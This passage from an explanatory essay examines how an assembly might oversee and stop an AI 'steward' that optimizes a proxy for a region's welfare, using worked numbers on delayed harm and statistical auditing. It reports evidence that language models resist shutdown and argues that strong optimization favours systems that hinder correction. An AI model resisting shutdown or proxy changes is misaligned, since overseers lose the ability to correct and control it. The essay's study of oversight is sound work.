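For example, suppose the four-value region uses all its resources to keep income and health at 4 each and ties and local say at about 5.8 each. The steward raises income and health, taking equally from the other two. Total value rises from 19.7 to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5, then falls. If the steward adds 2 points a year to both income and health, the total will have passed its peak and fallen to 19.5 by the first annual review. If it adds half a point a year, the assembly has time to change the proxy at the peak.

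Neth objects that people who could measure how much every value matters at every stage would hardly need a proxy. Under his own suggestion, chill optimization, people only have to notice when life is getting worse overall and stop the steward then.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The procedure may never reach the best state, and it could leave people worse off than they began if the decline starts immediately. But residents who feel that life has got worse can stop the steward without having to identify what they have lost, such as the queue. The loss of the queue alone would probably be too small to notice, so this works better when many small losses happen at once.

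Delay is a serious problem for this approach. The table continues the example with a steward that doesn't change course at the peak. The assembly stops it at the first annual review that shows total value at least 0.1 below its highest level.

| Yearly rise in income and in health | Delay before effects are visible | Year the steward stops | Ties and local say, each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
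| Starting point | – | – | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 0.5 | None | 3 | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | Three years | 6 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | None | 15 | 4.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.1 | Three years | 18 | 4.0 | 19.7 |

With a three-year delay, the faster steward destroys most of both unmeasured values before anyone sees a decline. The slower one does much less damage, but it takes ten years to reach the peak in total value that the faster one reaches in two. Its decline is also harder to detect, because total value falls by only 0.004 in the first year after the peak, compared with 0.11 under the faster steward.

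People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile group could make life worse while the steward was helping, so stopping it would be a mistake. A run of good harvests could also hide damage the steward was doing. Even an assembly that correctly blames the steward may have legal or institutional reasons to keep it running.

All these procedures require a system that accepts being stopped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the robot in their model must not hinder people from changing its proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong optimization favours systems that hinder such changes, since being stopped or restricted usually lowers their score. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play. He considers resistance to shutdown an easier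 problem than constructing an ideal proxy at every stage.

Restraint could help because officials in a working democracy normally leave office when they lose an election, and a steward that stayed close to that baseline would rarely resist removal. But even a perfectly obedient steward might be impossible to stop in practice. If nobody else had run the hospitals or buses for 20 years, switching it off could do more harm than leaving it on. The assembly would have to keep enough people trained to take over, and have them run services for a few weeks each year to test whether they could.

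### Checking the list and checking the restraint

An assembly can check much of a wide set of indicators without special expertise. Anyone can read the list, propose additions and visit a few villages to see whether the cohesion score matches what people there describe. But no inspection can show that the list is complete. Even Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's sampling test covers only requirements that somebody could have named.

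Restraint is harder to inspect. An auditor can find the penalty in the training code, but the penalty may not fully constrain the trained system, so the auditor also has to examine how the steward behaves. Comparing that behavior with a model of the officials isn't enough, for the reasons Cohen and colleagues give.

Auditors can check frequent decisions statistically. To be 95 per cent confident that a steward takes some drastic step in fewer than one decision in 1,000, they need to see about 3,000 decisions in a row without it. That is feasible for building permits but impossible for choices that come up once in a generation, such as whether to resettle a valley.

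Some forms of restraint are easier to verify because they work outside the AI system. If a steward's plan is to be picked at random from its best ones, the assembly can publish those plans and draw one in public. That confirms that the choice was random, but not that the plans resemble what officials would have drafted. The assembly can also limit the steward's authority, for example by letting it close at most one clinic a year. A rival region could verify that limit by counting clinics, which makes it a better basis for an agreement than a penalty in the steward's software.

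Auditors can sometimes detect a failure of restraint without knowing which value is at risk. If officials never moved more than one or two counters online in a year and the steward moves all of them in a month, an auditor can see that this is unusual even if nobody has thought about the queue. A full set of indicators might show only that the service had become faster. But if the steward moves one counter a year, as officials sometimes did, the auditor will probably see nothing wrong either.
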